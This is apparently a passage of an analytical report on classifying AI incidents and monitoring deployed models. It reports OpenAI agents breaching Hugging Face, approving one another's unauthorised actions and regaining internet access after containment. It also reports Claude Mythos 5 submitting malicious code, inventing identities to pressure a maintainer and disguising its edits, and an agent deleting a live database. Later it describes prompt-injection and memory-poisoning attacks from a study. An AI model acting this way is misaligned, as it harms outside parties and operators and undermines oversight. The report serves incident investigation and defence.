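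Hugging Face saw this as an attack from outside. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement but did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day, partly because its staff had found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. The same events were therefore a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive later said the company believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", but Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion regardless of intent.

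OpenAI had instructed its agents to exploit software, but not Hugging Face's, and it describes the dangerous actions as ones "that no human directed". However, the agents did direct one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted its approval with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. The definition refers to "one or more" agents, so an investigator can treat the whole group as the source. The definition would be harder to apply if the approving agent belonged to a different company, because the investigator would have to decide whether that agent was an adversary.

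OpenAI had warnings before July. On 8 May, an agent in training tried to reach the internet to finish a blocked task. The attempt failed, and would now be a good candidate for a near-miss. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the software store. They took the store offline, blocked the known weaknesses and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and internet access again.

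The takeover of the software store was already a control incident under the October definition, which does not require an outsider to be affected. OpenAI's responders treated it as an outage and a security weakness, and repaired it accordingly. OpenAI says that the leaders of that response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. How responders class an incident can therefore affect whether they fix only the damaged system or also stop the agents.

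### Claude Mythos 5 and a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

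In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so Mythos 5 had not escaped from its test environment. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without this mistake.

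The case therefore depends on the word "implicit" in the definition. Few operators would think to write "do not invent people to deceive a stranger", so a definition limited to written rules could have excluded the worst action in the test. But implicit rules are easiest to see after something has gone wrong, and an operator could be tempted to call any action it regrets a control incident. Stating the limits in advance, as the agencies recommend, makes disputes about implicit rules less likely. At least one written rule did apply in this case, as GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service.

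AISI later tested whether clearer information would have stopped the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). The researchers restarted the task in a simulator with no internet access, starting from a summary of the model's earlier work. They edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

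With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. The ban helped a lot, but an operator could not safely rely on it alone. It might have worked better in the operator's own instructions, where such limits normally appear.

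The model often stated that the maintainer was simulated, but gave poor reasons, such as the project containing a file for AI coding assistants, which is common in projects run by people. All the clearly invalid justifications the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches conclusions that let it continue the task. An investigator who accepted the model's explanation would wrongly record the behaviour as a reasonable mistake about who was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which found unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

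Other models behaved similarly. Researchers ran 100 simulated scenarios several times, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. None of the other six models did so in more than 8% of runs, and two never did. These rates are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real ones. Newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were more likely to recognise that the scenario was a test of their alignment.

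### A deleted production database

In April 2026, PocketOS founder Jer Crane reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the live database of his company, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A single command wiped the database and its backups, causing an outage of about 30 hours. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

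Crane had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent had a problem with its credentials and deleted the live database without stopping to ask what to do. Nobody had told it to delete the database, so the action was uninstructed, and the damage was significant.

Notebookcheck reported that the agent later admitted to breaking every safety rule it had been given. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible confession without an accurate record of its own reasons. The agent's written instructions and the log of its commands would be better evidence. An AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) instead attributes the deletion to a misinterpretation of the task.

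The case appears to meet the agencies' definition under either explanation, because the definition does not require an agent to know that it is breaking a rule. The case differs from an ordinary agent error because the PocketOS agent crossed a limit by acting on a live system when its task concerned a test copy. If the refund agent pays £25 instead of £40, it makes a mistake within its assigned job.

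The infrastructure also had a weakness. Railway, the company's cloud provider, allowed one command to delete both the database and its backups, so an employee could have caused the same loss by mistake. Separate backups would have limited the damage in either case, but they would not have made the agent more likely to stop and ask.

### How common are control incidents?

Nobody has a reliable overall rate for uninstructed harmful actions. The most extensive published search is in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It later found a fourth in relevant transcripts that it had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found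 no other case of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic's four cases in 481 million are a tiny proportion, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. The two figures are compatible because most of Anthropic's transcripts showed no sign of internet access, whereas AISI gave capable models a hard task, open internet access and no cyber filters. Neither figure would be a sensible estimate for a retailer's refund agent.

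Anthropic's search may also have missed cases. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the four incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified. A reviewer should therefore compare an agent's actions with what it was permitted to do, and not rely on its stated reasons.

Other large numbers are harder to use. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments over the summer. That is an estimate of what companies may have missed, not a count of confirmed cases. Cyera, a security company that sells software for controlling agents, counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker in *Agent-Inflicted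 Damage*. Even if every case is genuine, this is not a count of control incidents, since an agent can cause damage through an ordinary error.

### A fault, a violation or a class of its own?

There are three plausible ways to class these actions, and each leads to a different investigation.

| Classification | Who leads the investigation | What they fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fault of training | The model's developer | Training tasks, rewards and tests before release |
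| Policy violation by the agent | The operator | Instructions, permissions, monitoring and checks |
| A class of its own | The operator and developer together, ideally with an independent reviewer | Both the model and the controls around it |

One argument for classing these actions as system faults is that training may have produced the harmful tendency. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training had reinforced them. For example, the developers rewarded an agent that had copied a hidden program it was supposed to recreate. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect that training favoured task completion over sound reasoning in Mythos 5, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. If these explanations are right, a lasting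 repair must change training, for example by rewarding agents for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

But training is only part of the cause. In a test that OpenAI created after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A customer such as PocketOS also cannot retrain the model it uses. The usual way to diagnose a fault is to repair one part and see whether the problem disappears. This could give false reassurance with an agent because, unlike a broken component, it may look for a way around the repair, as OpenAI's agents did within a day of the tests resuming.

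If an agent's uninstructed harmful action is classed as a policy violation, an operator can confirm the violation without first explaining the model's behaviour, and can then act quickly. AISI tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations before resuming most of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These measures can reduce the harm from a model however it was trained.

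However, better controls may leave the underlying tendency in place. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the simulated scenarios, the main reason given in its output was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. For newer Claude models, the reason given was mostly that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. An operator that only adds obstacles may stop Mythos 5 on its own systems, but the model could still cause harm somewhere with weaker controls, so the operator needs to tell the developer what happened.

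The strongest reason for a separate class is that it could prompt the parties involved to share evidence early, since none of them has all of it. The operator has the agent's trace, the developer has the training records, and a victim such as Hugging Face has logs of the damage. The agencies' practices also include informing affected parties, the government and the public, which a company would not normally do after a minor breach of its refund rules.

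A separate class could also draw attention away from human decisions. AISI acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and OpenAI had not run its usual monitoring on the tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Investigators should still ask who removed the safeguards, even when the AI system is called the "source" of an incident.

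The choice of investigator matters for the same reason. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine its agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July only, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June, when OpenAI could have prevented the breach. Johnson reports criticism that AI companies rely too heavily on a small group of such organisations instead of established incident-response firms. OpenAI also used one of those firms, CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Any independent reviewer needs access to the period before the harm as well as to the harm itself.

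On balance, control incidents are better treated as a special kind of policy violation than as a fifth class. By definition, every control incident compromises an explicit or implicit limit set by the operator, so a fifth class would force investigators to choose between two labels that both apply. The special label is still worth recording because an ordinary policy violation would not normally lead anyone to examine the model's training.

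If the refund agent skipped hundreds of returns checks without instruction, the retailer would record a policy violation and mark it as a control incident. The retailer would stop the agent, preserve the trace and report the case to the model's developer. If the developer found that training had caused the behaviour, the retailer could add a system fault to the same record.

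## Which unexpected events are legitimate, and how are they recognised?

An AI system can behave unusually even when nobody has attacked it, nothing has broken and everyone has followed the rules. In the retailer's recall, 400 extra customers asked for refunds they were owed, and the agent paid them. Such an event is legitimate if the people behind it were entitled to act as they did and the records describe their actions truthfully. A legitimate surge can still do harm by exhausting a refund budget or overloading a service.

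Many of these events surprise only part of the organisation. Marketing staff may plan a promotion for months without telling the engineers who monitor the refund agent, and directors may know about a merger long before anyone else. To recognise such an event, the engineers often just need information that a colleague already has. Other events, such as a jump in the price of oil, may surprise the whole company.

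### What each kind of event changes

| Event | What may change at the retailer | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand surge | Workload: complaints triple and customers wait longer | A recall notice or news report |
| Promotion | Workload: orders rise at once, and refunds rise a week or two later | The sales calendar |
| Merger | Inputs: another company's customers write in, with unfamiliar order numbers | The list of transferred accounts |
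| New product | Inputs: complaints mention an item that appears in no past case | The product catalogue and launch date |
| Price shock | Outputs and cost: a £90 coffee machine now sells for £110, so its refunds need approval | Supplier invoices and price lists |
| New regulation | Outputs: the correct decision on the same complaint is different | The legal text and the date it takes effect |
| Supplier's model update | Outputs and cost: the same complaint gets a longer answer, which uses more tokens | Release notes and the model version in the trace |

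A new regulation or a model update can change what the agent does, or should do, while customers' messages stay the same. An operator who monitors only inputs would miss both. A model update is a business event only if the new version works as the supplier intended, and an update that contains a bug is a system fault.

### The rush for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, demand for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, exceeded the company's computing capacity. OpenAI had first limited access to a handful of business customers to allow time to add capacity. Soon after it opened the model to paying users, product executive Thibault Sottiaux called demand "unprecedented" and warned that OpenAI might have to pause subscriptions. The next day, 10 September, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan, according to Osmonbekov's *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026).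 Sottiaux said this plan put the most strain on OpenAI's systems. Existing subscribers kept their access.

An estimate of the load based only on the number of users would probably have been too low. Astra can operate a computer much as a person does, and OpenAI said it could use up a subscriber's allowance faster than the company's previous flagship model.

OpenAI had already paused sign-ups to a $20 plan in November 2023, when its first developer conference caused a surge in use. Its available computing capacity then grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, but this was still not enough for Astra. A company can therefore expect a surge after a launch and still be surprised by its size. The Chinese company Moonshot AI also paused new subscriptions in July 2026, when demand for its Kimi K3 model came close to the company's capacity within 48 hours. An analyst quoted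 in ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) thought Moonshot had probably not fully anticipated the model's popularity.

Trouble that follows a launch is not necessarily caused by demand. On 3 September, in the week that OpenAI launched Astra, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, but the companies' explanations all point to system faults. OpenAI attributed its first disruption that day to a routing error, Anthropic attributed its own to an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) adds that there was no public confirmation of whether the outages had a common cause.

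### Input drift and concept drift

A business event can change the cases that a model receives, the correct answers to those cases, or both. Let X be an input, such as a complaint with its order record, and Y the correct outcome, such as whether the retailer owes a refund. Input drift is a change in P(X), which is how often each kind of input occurs. Concept drift is a change in P(Y given X), which is how likely each outcome is for a particular input.

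During the kettle recall, P(X) changes because many more complaints are about kettles. A customer with a broken kettle is still owed a full refund, so the agent's old rule remains correct. If a new law extends the return period from 30 days to 60, customers may write the same messages as before, but the agent would now be wrong to refuse someone who returns a kettle on day 45.

If a rule gives the best answer to every possible input, only concept drift, a change in P(Y given X), can make it wrong. The best answer to a complaint depends on the likely outcomes for that complaint, so a change in P(X) makes some complaints more common without changing the best answer to any of them.

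Input drift can still lower a model's average accuracy, because models are more accurate on some cases than others. Suppose the refund agent is right on 95% of simple complaints and 70% of complicated ones. If 90% of complaints are simple, it is right 92.5% of the time. If a merger brings in customers with unusual contracts and the share of simple complaints drops to half, the agent's accuracy falls to 82.5%, even though it handles each type as well as before. The retailer might need a better model for complicated complaints, but it would have no reason to reverse the rules for simple ones.

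The 2020 pandemic produced severe concept drift. In April 2020, a model that forecasts airline bookings from the route, fare and time of year would have received the same route and month as in April 2019, and perhaps a similar fare, but travel restrictions had stopped most people from flying. The long-standing relationship between these inputs and bookings suddenly no longer held. Retraining the model only on the lockdown months would have made its forecasts too low when restrictions ended and people began to travel again. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, mention that COVID-19 also invalidated diagnostic models from before the pandemic.

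Lafrance and colleagues tested whether ordinary monitoring would detect pure concept drift. They built a simulator from a survey of technology workers' mental health. A classifier predicted whether each person had sought treatment, partly from how much a mental-health condition interfered with their work. They gradually weakened the link between interference and treatment by up to half, as might happen if more people chose self-help, while keeping the distribution of inputs the same.

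The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the three types of input monitor gave a reliable alarm. One sometimes crossed its threshold, but its alarms were unrelated to the amount of drift. A simulation based on one survey cannot show how much accuracy another system would lose. But the monitors' failure follows from the definition of concept drift, since a test that examines only the inputs cannot detect a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome.

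The operator needs correct outcomes to detect concept drift directly, and these often arrive late. The retailer may not learn for weeks that a customer was owed money. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, explains that operators therefore use drift in inputs or predictions as a substitute for measuring accuracy. This substitute can miss real problems, as in the simulation, and can raise an alarm when the model is working well.

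An overall measure can also hide a serious local change. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) study models that detect toxic comments in *DriftGuard*. A small rise in abuse against one group may matter greatly even if language across the site has barely changed. Their system therefore tracks identity-based attacks and missed toxic comments as well as overall drift. The retailer could similarly check kettle refunds separately from other refunds.

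Treating every unfamiliar input as suspicious would create a lot of work for reviewers. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that sends unfamiliar or ambiguous recordings for review. Genuine speech can look unfamiliar because of a new speaker, language or compression method. On one collection, a detector alone accepted 59.43% of the fake recordings as genuine. The monitor reduced the share accepted without review to below 1%, but it did so by sending 99.7% of all recordings in that collection to review.

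### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI), which is widely used in credit scoring, summarises input drift in one number. An analyst divides the values of an input into bins, then compares the actual share of cases in each bin, a, with the expected share, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e).

The symbol Σ means that the analyst adds up the results for all bins. Suppose the retailer sorts refund requests by the customer's reason. It expects shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but on one day it gets 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

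| Reason | Expected share, e | Actual share, a | a − e | ln(a / e) | (a − e) ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Late delivery | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken goods | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.241** |

The product of a − e and ln(a / e) is never negative, because the two always have the same sign, so a fall in one bin cannot cancel a rise in another. Many companies set the alarm threshold at 0.2, so a result of 0.24 would trigger it.

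A PSI of about 0.24 does not identify the cause, because the formula uses only the shares. A recall, fraudsters who falsely report broken goods, or a faulty data pipeline that records the wrong reason could all produce the same shares. PSI is also the same if the expected and actual shares are swapped, so it does not show whether reports of broken goods have risen or fallen.

PSI also doesn't measure the total number of cases. If refund requests triple but the mix of reasons stays the same, PSI is zero. The retailer therefore needs to monitor volume separately, or it could miss the slow payments service that caused the agent to pay every refund three times.

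### False alarms from repeated tests

A detector that rarely gives a false alarm on one input can give many when it checks hundreds of inputs every day. Suppose the retailer monitors 200 independent features and tests each one daily with a false positive rate of 1%. If nothing has changed, it should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day. The chance of no false alarms on a given day is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is about 87%.

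Real features are often related. Order value and refund value, for instance, tend to rise together. False alarms would still average two a day, but they would come in clusters, so more days would have none and some would have many. A cluster might look more convincing than a single alarm, even if one chance fluctuation caused every alarm in it.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false positive rate by the number of tests. To limit the chance of any false alarm to about 5% a day, the retailer would use a rate of 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025 for each feature. It would then have a false alarm about once every 20 days but would miss more small changes. The retailer could also investigate only alarms that last for two days, which would delay its response to a real event.

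*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms from five detectors, using about 30,000 records with 14 features from a public dataset on adults' incomes. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring by drawing each day's batch at random from the reference data, so any alarm was false. The batches ranged from 50 to 500 records, and Singh repeated each test with five random seeds.

In a second test, Singh introduced real drift by gradually shifting people's ages over ten days. The last column of the table gives the share of those days on which each detector raised an alarm, for a shift of 20 years.

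| Detector | How it compares old and new data | False-alarm days out of 30, batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 300 | Drift days caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | Shares in ten bins | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test | The largest gap between two cumulative distributions | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | The difference between two estimated densities | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
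| Maximum mean discrepancy | A distance calculated from all features together | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | How well a classifier can tell old records from new ones | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 46% |

PSI was useless on small batches. It gave a false alarm every day at 50 records and on 12.2 of the 30 days at 150, but none from 300 records up. This is because small samples vary a lot by chance, while the usual PSI threshold is 0.2 whatever the sample size. When nothing has changed and the reference dataset is very large, the average PSI is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new cases. With ten bins and 50 cases, the average is 9 / 50 = 0.18 for each feature, which is close to the threshold. With 500 cases, it is 0.018.

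Having few false alarms is not enough to make a detector useful. Maximum mean discrepancy produced almost none, but it missed the age shift completely. The KS test did best overall in this experiment, but with a smaller shift of five years it raised an alarm on only 30% of the drift days, compared with 40% for PSI.

Singh's conclusions about the Bonferroni correction are less reliable. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. The figures for the KS test are also surprisingly low. Testing 14 independent features at a 5% false positive rate without correction should produce a false alarm on about 15 of the 30 days, but the reported figure is 0.4 at most. The software may already have applied a correction in the version described as uncorrected. This does not affect the PSI results, but operators should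 measure any detector's false alarms on their own quiet days before relying on it.

### Flash crowds and denial-of-service attacks

A flash crowd is a sudden surge of genuine users. In a denial-of-service attack, someone deliberately overloads a system to make it slow or unavailable. Both can produce the same graph of total requests, so the operator has to look at what individual visitors do to tell them apart.

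Suppose the refund agent normally serves 200 customers an afternoon, who send four messages each. During a recall, 600 customers send four messages each, for a total of 2,400. In an attack, the usual 200 customers send 800 messages and 20 hostile accounts send 80 each, which also makes 2,400. The number of messages per account distinguishes the two cases.

Genuine customers also tend to read the replies, give an order number and stop once they get their refund. Those who respond to a recall should have bought the recalled product. A crude attack tool may repeat the same computationally heavy request and ignore the reply. But a careful attacker can use thousands of accounts and imitate normal conversations, in which case no single pattern is enough to distinguish the attack from genuine demand.

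Automated activity is weaker evidence of an attack than it used to be because customers now have AI agents. An agent that checks on a refund every ten seconds may look like an attack tool even when the customer is owed the money. An account's age can also mislead. Customers responding to a product recall should have old orders, but a popular new product naturally attracts people with new accounts.

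The operator can often protect the service before it knows what kind of event it faces. It can limit requests per account, queue new requests and reserve capacity for existing customers. OpenAI and Moonshot chose to protect existing subscribers when demand rose. Blocking every new visitor from a region would be riskier, since in a flash crowd most of them would be genuine.

### Calendars, release logs and the news

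Context-aware monitoring combines measurements of the model with information about the business and the systems around it. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of the approach and defines context as any information beyond the model's inputs and predictions and the correct outcomes.

One example is a website that predicts which customers will leave. Visits by younger users suddenly fall, and a drift alarm goes off. If a marketing campaign has temporarily attracted older shoppers, the operator can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed younger customers' behaviour, the model may need retraining. If someone has changed the format of the data, an engineer has to repair the pipeline. The alarm is the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check the campaign calendar, news about competitors and the pipeline's error logs.

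Companies already use such information, but often informally. Leest and colleagues report that engineers tend to write monitoring rules from their own judgement and record the reasons only in chat messages or personal notes. When an engineer leaves, a colleague may not know why an alarm goes off at 10% or which week of the year is always unusual.

A sales calendar can improve the baseline for normal behaviour. A count of 600 refunds is 16 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary afternoons. Suppose the retailer averaged 500 refunds after past promotions, with a standard deviation of 60. In the week after another promotion, 600 refunds would be (600 − 500) / 60 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations above the mean and would need no urgent response.

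Release logs help identify changes caused by model updates. If the agent's answers become 50% longer at two o'clock and the supplier released a new model version at 1:58, the update is a plausible cause. The retailer can test this by sending the same old complaints to both versions, if the supplier still offers the earlier one. If only the new version gives longer answers, that is good evidence that the update caused the change.

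Sometimes the relevant record is in the news. In early March 2026, Anthropic thanked users for their patience during a Claude outage and mentioned "unprecedented demand" over the previous week, according to Carrier Management (2026). Part of that demand came from people boycotting ChatGPT over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026). No product calendar would have included this event. In its statement, Anthropic did not say that demand had caused the outage, so the surge's role in the failure was less certain than the surge itself.

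An event should account for an anomaly's size and details, as well as its date, before it is accepted as the explanation. If the retailer has 400 extra refund requests on the day of a kettle recall and 390 concern the recalled model, the recall explains nearly all of them. If only 250 do, the other 150 need a different explanation.

Switching off alarms during a known event would also be unwise, because promotions are public and a fraudster could wait for one. The retailer should raise the expected number of refunds for that week but keep its checks on duplicate payments, approvals and proof of purchase.

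### What to do once the event is confirmed

The system may handle an event badly even if the event is legitimate, so the retailer first has to revalidate the model by testing it again on cases from the new conditions. Staff might check a random sample of 200 recall refunds against the recall notice. If the agent was right in 190 of them, its estimated accuracy would be 95%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The sample should consist of recall cases, because good results on a larger sample of ordinary complaints could hide errors on recalls.

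If the model does badly, retraining it on deliberately chosen cases may work better than retraining it on a random selection of recent ones. Xin and colleagues chose comments that their model was likely to misclassify or classified with low confidence, along with comments about people's identities. Retraining on these raised the share of toxic comments that the model detected in a new collection of hateful comments from 71% to 85%, and worked better than retraining on a balanced random sample. For a short event, the retailer may do better to send difficult cases to staff and leave the model unchanged.

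Thresholds need similar care. Suppose the retailer calculates its normal range from 20 afternoons with an average of 200 refunds and a standard deviation of 25. If it adds the recall afternoon with 600 refunds, the average rises to 219 and the standard deviation to about 90. An afternoon with 400 refunds would then be two standard deviations above the average instead of eight, and might not trigger an alarm. The retailer should therefore label the recall data and exclude it when calculating the normal range, but keep it for comparison with future recalls. A merger or a new law has lasting effects, so it requires a permanent new range.

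Some of the decisions concern money. At £40 per kettle, 400 refunds cost £16,000, and the finance department has to decide where that money comes from and whether to claim it from the manufacturer. For an AI service, the scarce resource may be computing capacity. When OpenAI reopened its $200 plan on 30 September, it offered about half the previous allowance, valued at the prices it charges software developers. OpenAI said that cheaper models and the removal of a five-hour limit should compensate, according to Keverenge's *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (2026). A month later, after subscribers objected to planned cuts in usage limits, it doubled the limits on several plans, according to McNeal's *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (2026). OpenAI had identified the surge within days but took weeks to settle how much each customer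 could use.

One named person should be responsible for the event. For a recall at the retailer, this might be the product-safety manager. For a model update, it might be the engineer who manages the supplier's contract. This person records the evidence, approves temporary thresholds and sets a date to remove them. If refunds are still high after most buyers have returned their kettles, the same person must reopen the investigation.

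## Can the classes be told apart from the evidence?

A detector can show that 600 refunds in one afternoon is far above normal, but the class depends on the cause or intent, which can't be determined from the count. Even a full trace may not be enough to identify the class. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) examined 836 errors from ordinary agent runs and found that 452 were of kinds an attacker could also trigger.

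### Attacks and faults in industrial control

Engineers who run power grids and water plants faced this problem before AI agents were common. Sensors in these systems measure pressure or flow, and controllers respond by opening valves and starting pumps. A false pressure reading may come from a broken sensor or from an intruder who changed the number.

Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) interviewed 19 people, including security researchers and engineers at steel and water plants, for *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (industrial control systems). Eighteen of them either had no method for telling attacks from faults or knew of none that was close to reliable.

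Plants usually keep running while maintenance staff repair a faulty part, but an attack alarm can shut a plant for hours. If staff mistake a broken sensor for an attack, the plant loses production unnecessarily. If they mistake an attack for a fault, they may replace a healthy sensor while the intruder still has access. Ahmed and colleagues add that faults are frequent enough for a clever intruder to hide among them.

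In a test version of a water network, one pressure sensor recorded an attack that caused a leak, and another recorded a fault that resembled a leak. A statistical detector cannot distinguish the two sets of readings.

The paper suggests several ways to tell faults from attacks, one of which uses cause and effect. If the valve at a tank's inlet fails, the flow sensor next to it also changes, but a broken flow sensor does not move the valve. An attacker who wants a false flow reading to look plausible has to falsify the valve's state too, so changes in several devices at once may point to an attack. Ahmed and colleagues also expect faults to be abrupt and short, and attacks to last longer. They did not test these ideas, and exceptions are easy to find. For example, a cut wire is a permanent fault, and an attacker can imitate a brief fault.

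Their suggestion to combine physical measurements with network records is more promising, because an intruder who alters a message may leave evidence in the network even if the physical effect is the same as a fault's.

### Three records of the same reading

Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed this idea in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis*. Their method is for software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small energy sources. It compares a field measurement, the network packet that carried it, and the log of the application that received it.

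1. An analyst takes the abnormal measurement from the incident report and finds the program variables that hold it.
2. The method traces those variables backward through the code to where the data enters, and forward to where a command leaves for the equipment.
3. It removes the less important steps from the resulting map, which in one case shrank from 57 to 41.
4. The analyst keeps the paths that fit the events of the incident.
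5. The method compares the three records with one another and with past normal values. It also checks whether each later value in the program follows from the earlier ones.
6. The analyst decides on the most likely cause.

Ahsan and colleagues applied the method to five invented incidents.

| What really happened | Field, packet and log | Inside the program | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system fault | All agree on a value outside the normal range | Later values follow as expected | Fault |
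| An attacker injected false data | The field shows about 1.16 million, the packet and log about 1.43 million | Later values follow as expected | Attack |
| An attacker corrupted the program's memory | All agree on normal values | A power value changes for no valid reason | Attack |
| An attacker corrupted a calculation | All agree on slightly unusual values | A power value changes for no valid reason | Attack |
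| A system fault, and an attacker altered the packet | The field shows about 1.97 million, the packet and log about 1.90 million | Later values follow as expected | Attack |

They count the last result as an error because a fault caused the failure. But an attacker had also altered the packet, so the incident had two causes, and the method's answer of "attack" was more incomplete than false.

The five invented cases show how the method works, but they are too few to estimate how often it is right. The method would also probably misclassify two kinds of event. If an attacker falsifies a reading before the field record captures it, all three records will agree and the attack will look like a fault. An ordinary software bug that changes a value inside the program would look like memory corruption.

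The retailer could make a similar comparison. If its website received one refund request, the agent's trace shows three payment calls and the bank paid three times, the duplication began in the agent and not at the bank. The retailer would still have to find out why the agent made three calls.

### LumiMAS

LumiMAS (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) monitors applications in which several AI agents work together. It first detects an anomaly, then uses language models to identify its type and the agent where it began. The researchers tested it on both attacks and errors, so their results bear directly on whether the two can be told apart.

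They used seven applications, including trip planners, a story generator, a writer of Instagram posts and a team of agents that reads home inspection reports. They built two of the seven specifically to study hallucinations and bias. The attacks on the others were of three types:

- **Direct prompt injection**, in three versions. One added false information to the user's request, one made the agent produce badly formatted output and waste computing, and one planted an instruction that took effect only for an agent with a certain name.
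- **Indirect prompt injection**, through a web page that lured agents into following deceptive links again and again.
- **Memory poisoning**, through false entries in a database that the agents consulted.

The detector learned from more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. Like Trajectory Guard, it flags runs it reconstructs poorly as likely anomalies. One version uses performance data such as running time, token counts and tool use, another uses the meaning of the agents' text, and a third combines the two.

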